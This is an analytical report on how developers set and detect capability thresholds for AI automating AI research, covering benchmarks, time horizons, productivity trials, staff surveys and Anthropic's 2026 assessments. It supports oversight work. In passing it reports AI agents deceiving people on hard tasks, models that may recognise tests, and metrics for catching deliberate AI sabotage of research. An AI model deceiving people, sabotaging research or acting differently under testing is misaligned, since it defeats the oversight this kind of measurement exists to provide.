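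Testers can look for these abilities, but some models already have them. METR found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people, so the bill, read literally, could ban systems in everyday use. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. For that to be true, the department would need to specify how much deception or help with weapons counts. The bill would also require the department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, but Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

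President Trump has meanwhile used the word much more loosely. An executive order that month rebranded AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Any law that used the word as a trigger would therefore need its own definition. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by determining which models it covers by the computing power used to train them. Computing power is a weaker indicator of what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training starts.

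### Objections and replies

A model may become dangerous before it reaches a general milestone such as AGI. Harm may come from its strongest abilities, so waiting for the rest to catch up makes little sense. For example, a model that was superhuman at hacking but could not transcribe music would not be AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, years before most experts expect AGI.

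Supporters can reply that general milestones would supplement specific thresholds. They can also set the milestone lower so that it triggers earlier. This helps, but a low milestone will often trigger when there is no new danger, so it cannot justify a measure as disruptive as a halt each time.

A developer's financial interests could also affect when it declares AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration under its old contract with Microsoft, but would stand to lose from one under a safety rule that required a pause. The same company could therefore have reasons to declare AGI early for one purpose and late for another. An independent panel would help, provided the developer did not choose its members or control the evidence they saw.

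General measures are most useful for deciding when to reassess risks. A developer could commit to reassessing all its risks, including those without their own thresholds, whenever its best model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose by 10 percentage points. Starting from 15.8%, the next review would come at 25.8%, whether or not anyone called the model AGI.

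## Choosing indicators that give warning before a threshold is crossed

A rise of 10 points on the Remote Labor Index could prompt a developer to reassess its risks, but it wouldn't show how close a model was to any particular threshold. A useful indicator has to change early enough for people to build safeguards before the model crosses the threshold. It should be hard to game, either by a developer that wants a different result or a model that recognises a test. It also has to stay informative near the threshold, when the developer needs it most.

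An indicator should change early and stay informative, but these requirements conflict. Scores on tests of a model's skills usually rise early, but the best models soon reach the top score, after which the tests can't show further progress. Records of what AI does inside a company stay informative for longer but tend to change late.

### Research-engineering benchmarks

The cheapest indicators are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), treats benchmarks of research skill as leading indicators, because a model can show a skill in a test before a company relies on that skill. Examples include RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering, and PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published papers.

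The main weakness of benchmarks is saturation, when scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the difference between scores of 95 and 98 could easily be due to chance. A developer then has to find harder tasks, as OpenAI did when it replaced some of its self-improvement tests. Scores on the new tasks don't continue the old trend.

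A high score can also exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* describe a study of SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether agents can fix real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. If the same proportion held for a model that scored 80%, only about 40% of its attempts would be good enough to use.

Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. If judgement is the last research skill that models acquire, a coding benchmark will give an early warning and then no further information until after the threshold is crossed.

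### Time horizons

Time horizons should avoid saturation, because testers can always add longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement:

1. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the rest.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, and reads the 50% horizon off it.

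GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes is an average across very different tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest tasks in the set limit what METR can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in that range, according to The Decoder. The set had too few long tasks. METR (2026) had also reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other times.

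The uncertainty was already large for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. If horizons double every 105 days, they take about a year to grow that much, so the measurement could only place the model within a range equal to about a year of progress.

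Errors in the estimated task lengths add to the problem. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for them might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but that the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour.

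Time horizons would miss progress outside software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, because most of the tasks come from those fields. Task lengths are also based on how long the work takes someone new to a project. A person who already knows the code may finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do two hours of that person's work.

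### Code written and research led by AI

A company's own records show whether people are using these skills. One popular measure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's early 2026 report that AI generated 50% of new code at Google.

The share of code written by AI becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% cuts the part that people write to a tenth of its previous size, though the change looks small. The share also doesn't measure what the code is for. A company could raise it by having AI write large amounts of unimportant code while people still chose every experiment. The total amount of code has no upper limit, but converting Anthropic's eight-fold increase into an estimate of how much research sped up required several uncertain assumptions.

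Anthropic has also estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which is closer to what a threshold for automated research is about. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an error in how those models judge research could distort the trend.

Two figures are also too few for a forecast. If the share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. But shares often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Fitting such a curve to 1% and 26% gives 92% for the same month.

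How much warning this indicator gives depends on the threshold. It could give early warning of a doubling in the pace of progress, which might come while people still led much of the research. It would give less warning of full automation, because it measures almost the same thing as that threshold does.

### Public optimisation contests

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In April, METR (2026) classified the records, four of which credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR considered none of the four a deep new idea, but they looked much like other recent records.

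Contests are harder to saturate than benchmarks, since nobody knows the fastest possible time. They also show how much human work each improvement takes. In July, METR (2026) used this to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Only below this budget would the agent achieve more than a person for the same money.

METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then ran six agents, spending more than $10,000, and estimated their horizons at $0 to $3,000. A $3,000 horizon corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.2%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found only random variation, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

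Unlike a saturated benchmark, which leaves a developer guessing, the expenditure horizon would give a warning even if it could no longer be measured. It would disappear if agents became better value at every budget. METR notes that if this happened across all of advanced AI research, it would count as automation under many companies' definitions.

Comparisons between models and people can change quickly. On a separate track of the speedrun, contestants reduce the number of training steps instead of the time. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The project's agents needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of processor time. A later table from Prime Intellect gives a human record of 2,600 steps and a best result of 2,726 for Claude Fable 5. An alert that is on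 whenever a model beats the human record could therefore switch on and then off again while models kept improving. Measuring each model from the same starting point would avoid this.

Contests would miss most of what happens inside an AI company. The speedrun covers one stage of training, for a model hundreds of times smaller than the most advanced ones, and improvements at that size may not work on larger models. Failed attempts don't appear in the record. Models may have seen earlier solutions in their training data, or their developers may have trained them on the contest itself. Either would make the models look better at research than they are.

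### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that track automation, its effect on AI progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. They rate how feasible each one is but do not estimate costs in money:

| Metric | Who would collect it | Feasibility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Companies and outside testers | High | Designing tests, computing power |
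| People, AI and mixed teams compared on research tasks | Companies and researchers | Moderate | Recruiting skilled participants |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches | Companies | Low to moderate | A realistic but isolated test environment |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies and outside testers | High | Making tests more realistic |
| Fall in computing power needed for a given score | Companies and researchers | Moderate to high | Possibly training extra models |
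| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Companies, with outside help on design | High | Staff time |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Low to moderate | Deciding which decisions count |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with outside software | Moderate | Tracking software, protecting privacy |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Companies | Low to moderate | Labelling AI's work and tracing faults |
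| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Low to moderate | Monitoring software, computing power |
| Number and performance of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | Moderate to high | Compiling staff records |
| How computing power is divided between uses | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | Moderate to high | Classifying computing jobs |
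| Computing's share of research spending | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | High | Little beyond existing accounts |
| What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Moderate to high | Keeping a list up to date |

The metrics that are easy to collect can be ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $800 million on computing for research and $200 million on everything else, so computing makes up 80% of its spending. If it spends another $1 billion on one large training run, that share rises to 90%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. Also tracking how the company divides its computing power would help, because it would show whether the extra computing went to training or to AI agents working inside the company.

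Some of the most useful metrics are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues include the use of computing power and AI's role in high-stakes decisions among these, and suggest that governments receive such figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They also warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. Independent checks would therefore matter more for these figures than for benchmark scores, which companies have a commercial reason to publish when the scores are good.

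Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics are lagging indicators. A single remaining bottleneck could also make the metrics misleading. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, most of the metrics would show extensive automation while progress stayed slow. Automating that last step could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

The list of permissions is probably the best company record for early warning. A company has to allow AI to start training runs without approval before AI can do so routinely, whereas defects and incidents appear only afterwards. The list is useful only if it matches practice, since a person who approves every request without reading it provides no check.

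### How far below the line an alert has to sit

An alert threshold has to allow for the progress that models make before the developer can act. If time horizons double every 105 days, then over a six-month gap between assessments (about 182 days) they grow by:

2^(182 ÷ 105) ≈ 3.3

A model just below the alert threshold at one assessment could therefore have a horizon 3.3 times as long by the next, so the alert threshold must be no more than about 30% of the main threshold. For the proposed halt at a two-month horizon, or about 350 working hours, the alert threshold would be at most about 105 hours.

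This leaves no time to build anything. If safeguards take another three months, the alert has to cover nine months of growth:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 135 days | 2.6-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 105 days | 3.3-fold | 6.1-fold |
| 52.5 days | 11-fold | 37-fold |

With a doubling time of 105 days, the alert for a 350-hour threshold falls to about 57 hours. Measurement error lowers it further. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the best estimate, and allowing for an error of that size lowers the alert to 25 hours, which the best models have already passed. Outsiders need an even larger margin because they see a model only after its release, and every three months of delay nearly doubles the margin required.

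The calculation assumes that multiplying the time horizon by a given factor always represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple. A fixed multiple is therefore a reasonable margin for today's horizons, but some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from horizons passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

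### Buffers in company policies

Google bases its alert thresholds on test results, expert assessments and other evidence. When a model reaches one, Google draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. Google calls the distance between the alert and the main threshold a "safety buffer", but its framework does not specify a size or a minimum warning time.

The gap between assessments also varies. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have become substantially more capable. It also runs lighter checks after training. A buffer based on the usual time between releases could be too small for a model that Google improved and used internally for months. The stealth level has no alert threshold because it is a tracked level, and Google sets alerts only for its critical levels.

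Anthropic said in 2024 that it could not confidently predict a safety buffer, and the history of time horizons shows why. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. A six-month buffer based on the historical rate would have allowed for 1.8-fold growth, but at the 2025 rate time horizons would grow 2.6-fold in that period.

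That uncertainty is a reason to publish the assumptions behind a buffer. A developer could state how much growth its buffer covers, how long it expects safeguards to take, and what doubling time would lead it to move the alert. Outsiders could then see when the buffer had become too small.

### Whether developers can see a crossing coming

Progress has been fairly smooth, which is the best argument that developers can foresee crossing a threshold. METR found that steady doubling fitted time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Beyond this public trend, developers know how their unreleased models perform, how much work people give those models, and when the next large training run will finish.

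Forecasts based on the trend have been wrong, but close enough to be useful. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By November, the best models had reached roughly 40 hours. The gap between the median and that result is about 11 weeks of growth at the recent pace, which a nine-month buffer could absorb. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no such slowdown yet.

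Foresight relies on a trend that may break just when it matters. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, past growth will understate future growth. Cotra argued in November that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. If the doubling time halved even once, from 105 days to 52.5, a six-month buffer would last only three months.

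Internal data is less useful when people interpret it differently, and outsiders usually cannot settle these disagreements. METR, for example, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing the company's acceleration.

A developer with good internal data can probably predict to within several months when AI will cross a threshold for automated research, as long as AI's contribution grows gradually. That is precise enough to start building safeguards, but too rough to justify waiting until the expected date is near. These trends would give little warning of better stealth or persuasion, which need their own indicators.

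A developer can partly protect itself against saturated tests by basing the alert on the top of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered an alert set at 57 hours in February 2026, because the top of the confidence interval for its time horizon was 66 hours. The best estimate was only 12 hours, so this would probably have been a false alarm. But the alert would have required only a closer assessment, which is far less disruptive than a halt.

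## Using staff surveys and productivity trials as evidence

A closer assessment of automated research has to establish how much AI helps researchers. A company can run a productivity trial, in which it randomly assigns when people may use AI and compares the results. It can also survey its staff, asking them to estimate how much AI helps them or judge whether it could replace a colleague.

A trial can show that AI caused a speed-up, but only for the people, tasks and tools involved. Surveys are cheaper and can cover work that nobody could put into a trial. But to estimate their uplift, employees have to imagine doing the same job without AI, and people can be very bad at this.

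Both methods are most relevant to OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which concerns how much more each researcher achieves. They are less useful for thresholds such as Anthropic's, because faster researchers are only one cause of faster AI progress.

### The 2025 trial

The best-known trial dates from the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers working for METR's experiment on large public software projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years. The trial worked like this:

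1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. The developer did the work and reported how long it took, including any changes a reviewer wanted.

The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Developers could use AI for 136 of them, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

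Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because far more capable models have replaced the ones in the trial. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against generalising from it. The developers knew their code so well that AI could add little to their knowledge, and the projects were large, with many unwritten rules. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Someone starting a small new project might have saved a lot of time.

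The gap between belief and measurement still matters. These developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they did not know how AI would change those times, and staff surveys about uplift depend on respondents judging that effect correctly.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New developers took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR believed the true speed-up was probably larger but considered the data very weak evidence of its size.

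The main problem was that the developers and tasks AI would help most were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

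Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves nothing on five of them and 8 hours on each of the others, so it saves 40% overall. If the developer holds back from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers six tasks and measures a saving of only 13%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR later called this method "now unreliable". An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5% to 25% for different mixes of tasks and developers, but reweighting cannot fully make up for tasks that nobody submitted.

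This bias is dangerous for threshold decisions. As AI becomes more useful, more people refuse to work without it, so a trial of this kind understates uplift most when a model is close to the threshold.

### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic has relied more on asking its staff:

| When | Model | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | How much more productive AI made them | Median 2-fold, mean above 3-fold |
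| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Five did not at first answer "unlikely", but Anthropic reported that none believed it met the threshold |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 employees | How much the model increased their output | Median 4-fold |
| Autumn 2026 | Internal models | Staff, informally | How much uplift they were getting | About 12-fold |

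The surveys covered different people and may not have measured the same thing, so the rise from 2-fold to 12-fold may not reflect a real trend. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the true figure in March was somewhat below 4-fold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the March figure meant. Anthropic published more details in a later safety report. Redwood Research distinguishes four possible meanings:

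- **Working speed:** how much faster everyone would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, to achieve as much without AI.
- **Staff numbers:** how many times as many employees the company would need without AI.
- **Current tasks:** how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work:** how much of the work AI does.

Staff surveys and productivity trials can give very different numbers for the same company. Redwood Research roughly guessed that AI made staff at Anthropic work about 1.55 times as fast. It thought well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

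METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the results show how much the wording of the question matters. The median answer was 3-fold when METR asked how much AI had increased the speed of their work, but only 1.4-fold to 2-fold when it asked, in three different ways, how much AI had increased the value of their work.

The two differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and works the other 36 hours as before. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than before.

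METR also had doubts about the answers on value. Its own staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a 10-fold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The 12-fold figure comes from Cotra, who notes that it is close to the 10-fold uplift that a doubling of progress might require. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures are very uncertain. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, and speed and value differed as much as in METR's survey, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean a gain in value of about 5.6-fold to 8-fold.

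### METR's review of the 16-person survey

The February survey had the most direct effect on a threshold decision. Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on the survey to conclude that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

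The most serious problem was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have believed there was a 45% chance that the model would soon be able to replace a junior colleague, and Anthropic would still have reported that none of them thought it met the threshold, even though a 45% chance is far too high to rule out that capability.

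The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had said no, as many as 17% of its staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. With 150 people, that figure would fall to 2%. But a larger sample would not correct a mistake that most employees shared, such as underestimating what the model could do with better software around it.

The survey's framing may have encouraged low answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor problem.

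Anthropic then contacted the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of these conversations. But following up only the high answers biases the result. Some employees who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, and nobody asked them to reconsider.

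One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR described this as counting a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement in its report.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The model had also been public for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. That kind of evidence comes too late for a decision about release, and it is never available for a model a company uses only internally.

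METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording, and say how long each person had used the model. It suggested letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 1%. It also recommended tracking measures that could give earlier warning, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs.

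### From code output to researcher uplift

Records of output don't depend on people's beliefs about AI. Kwa's estimate of a 2.8-fold uplift for Anthropic's researchers is based on one such record, the eight-fold increase in code. The argument depends on how far the rest of a researcher's work acts as a bottleneck:

1. Before AI, a researcher spends half the time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments. AI speeds up only the coding.
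2. Suppose each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher would have only twice as much time for the other work, so the amount of code could only double.
3. The amount of code actually rose eight-fold. The bottleneck therefore cannot be that strict, provided researchers write only code that is worth their time.
4. If the bottleneck is looser, the eight-fold increase limits how large or small the uplift can be.

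The table gives some of Kwa's results for the last step:

| How easily code can replace other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With great difficulty | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| With difficulty | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| Easily | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so an eight-fold increase requires an enormous coding speed-up, which frees a lot of time for the other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Anthropic could find out which row is closest by recording how its researchers spend their time.

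The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. With the moderate assumption about replacement, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of the coding share, so a share of 30% gives 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3.

There are three main objections to treating all the extra code as real output. AI may write longer code for the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Developers may also write code that is barely useful, such as a dashboard nobody needs. And they may spend more time coding than they should because AI has made it more fun.

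If AI code is 1.83 times as long, which is Kwa's rough central estimate, and half of the remaining increase in output has no research value, the real increase is only about 2.2-fold and the uplift is about 1.5. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the earlier level, so longer code probably doesn't explain most of the later rise to eight times the earlier level. This answers the first objection well but not the other two, because people are more tempted to write unnecessary code when coding takes less effort.

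The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic has said the eight-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Why individual gains do not add up

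Even an accurate figure for each researcher would not give the speed-up for a team. Suppose a project takes ten days: four for writing code, two for colleagues to review it, and four waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes seven days. Everyone who writes code can truthfully report coding four times as fast, but the team is only about 1.4 times as fast. If the reviewers also need twice as long because there is more code to check, the project takes nine days, and the team is only about 1.1 times as fast as it was without AI.

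Something similar seems to happen in ordinary software companies. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes records that the software analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

Estimates of individual uplift can also miss some of AI's contribution. If agents run experiments overnight without a researcher's involvement, the work may not appear in anyone's estimate. A company might reorganise its teams around AI and gain more than any one employee would notice.

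Converting uplift into overall progress adds further uncertainty. Redwood Research estimated that a true four-fold increase in working speed would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling progress would take about a 5.3-fold increase. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would require about ten times the uplift it was observing, which would mean about 40-fold if its four-fold figure referred to working speed. A survey result of 10-fold would then be well above Redwood Research's estimate of what is needed but far below Anthropic's.

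### A design for threshold decisions

A company could combine a survey with a trial to help decide whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. An outside organisation should run both, and managers should not see individual answers.

For the survey, the organisation would choose 150 research staff at random and add all research managers, who may have a better view of what teams achieve. METR recommends asking managers or specialists in productivity. The survey would have a neutral title and two main questions:

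1. Without AI, how many months would you have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's?
2. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that this model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job within three months?

Managers would answer the first question for their team. The organisation would follow up with randomly selected people, regardless of their answers, and report missing answers as missing.

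The trial would involve 60 researchers for four weeks, with each working without AI for two weeks chosen at random. Using whole weeks avoids having to time tasks while several agents are running. Managers would list the work in advance, including experiment design and analysis as well as coding, and participants could not remove tasks. Reviewers would score the value of each week's output without being told whether the researcher had used AI, though they might sometimes guess.

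This would produce 240 weeks of results, about as many as there were tasks in the 2025 trial. If the results varied by a similar amount, a measured uplift of 2 would have a confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.3, which is precise enough to distinguish it from an uplift of 3. Value scores may vary more than task times do, so the company should run a small pilot first. At a company with 1,000 researchers, the 120 weeks without AI would be about 0.25% of a year's work.

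The trial's participants should also answer the survey, to show how far people's beliefs differ from the measurements. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by about half. A company that found a similar error could use it to correct the answers of everyone else it surveyed. It should measure the error again for each major new model.

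The company should then check both results against other records, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Lorica reports that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic combined employee surveys and about 15 interviews with data on performance, computing power and staffing. Records of people's work with AI agents can provide another check. METR (2026) collected 5,305 such records from seven of its staff and had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and METR treats these estimates as a rough upper limit on true uplift. Survey answers far above such a limit would need an explanation.

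Finally, the company should publish what each result would mean before collecting any data. Estimates of the uplift needed to double progress range from Kwa's 3.5 to Cotra's 10, leaving aside Anthropic's much higher figure. A cautious company could use the lower number to decide when to act and the higher one to decide when the evidence was conclusive:

| Result, after correcting the survey | Decision |
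|---|---|
| Both confidence intervals are entirely below 3.5, and other records show no acceleration | Treat the threshold as not crossed, and repeat in three months |
| Either interval reaches 3.5 or more, or other records show an unexplained acceleration | Treat the threshold as possibly crossed, apply its safeguards, and ask for an outside assessment |
| Both intervals are entirely above 10 | Treat the threshold as crossed |
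| More than 10% of those chosen for the trial refuse or drop out | Do not use the trial to rule out a crossing |

The last rule takes priority over the first, so that a company doesn't mistake its researchers' refusal to work without AI for evidence that AI hardly helps them.

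## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic assessed several times in 2026 whether its threshold for automated AI research had been crossed. It concluded in February and August that it had not, and in November that it had. Over the same period, Anthropic changed the test from replacing an entry-level researcher to doubling the pace of AI progress, and came to rely less on a staff survey and more on the trend in benchmark scores.

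### February: the entry-level line

On 10 February, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the entry-level threshold, though a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out. In its February risk report, Anthropic used the 16-person survey to rate the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. That rating seems to have been right, but METR, which accepted it in May, wrote that it would probably have rejected the rating on the report's evidence alone.

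By then Anthropic had replaced the entry-level threshold with a test of how fast AI was progressing. This required measuring progress across many models, so a survey about what one model could do was no longer enough.

### How the capability index works

Anthropic uses an index called AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index merges many benchmarks into one scale, even though few models have taken all of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams:

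1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks.
2. Give each model one unknown number, its capability (C).
3. Give each benchmark two unknown numbers, its difficulty (D) and its steepness (a), which is how sharply scores rise as models improve.
4. Find the values that best reproduce the real scores, using the formula below.

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. A model at 180 should score 95%, and one at 190 should score 98%. Each pair of models is 10 points apart in capability, but the scores differ by 23 percentage points in the first pair and only 3 in the second, so a few unlucky answers could hide the difference between the stronger models.

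This matters because the newest models show whether progress has sped up. *Section 2*, a summary of the safety tests Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview in April, notes that most benchmarks in the index were below that model's level. A few hard benchmarks therefore largely determined its position.

To measure acceleration, an analyst plots each model's capability against its date, chooses a break date, and fits one straight line to the models before the break and another to those after it. The multiplier is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first.

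Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gave results for different break dates:

| Break date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Later | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The slope before the break hardly changes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the second line, which covers fewer models and less time when the break is late.

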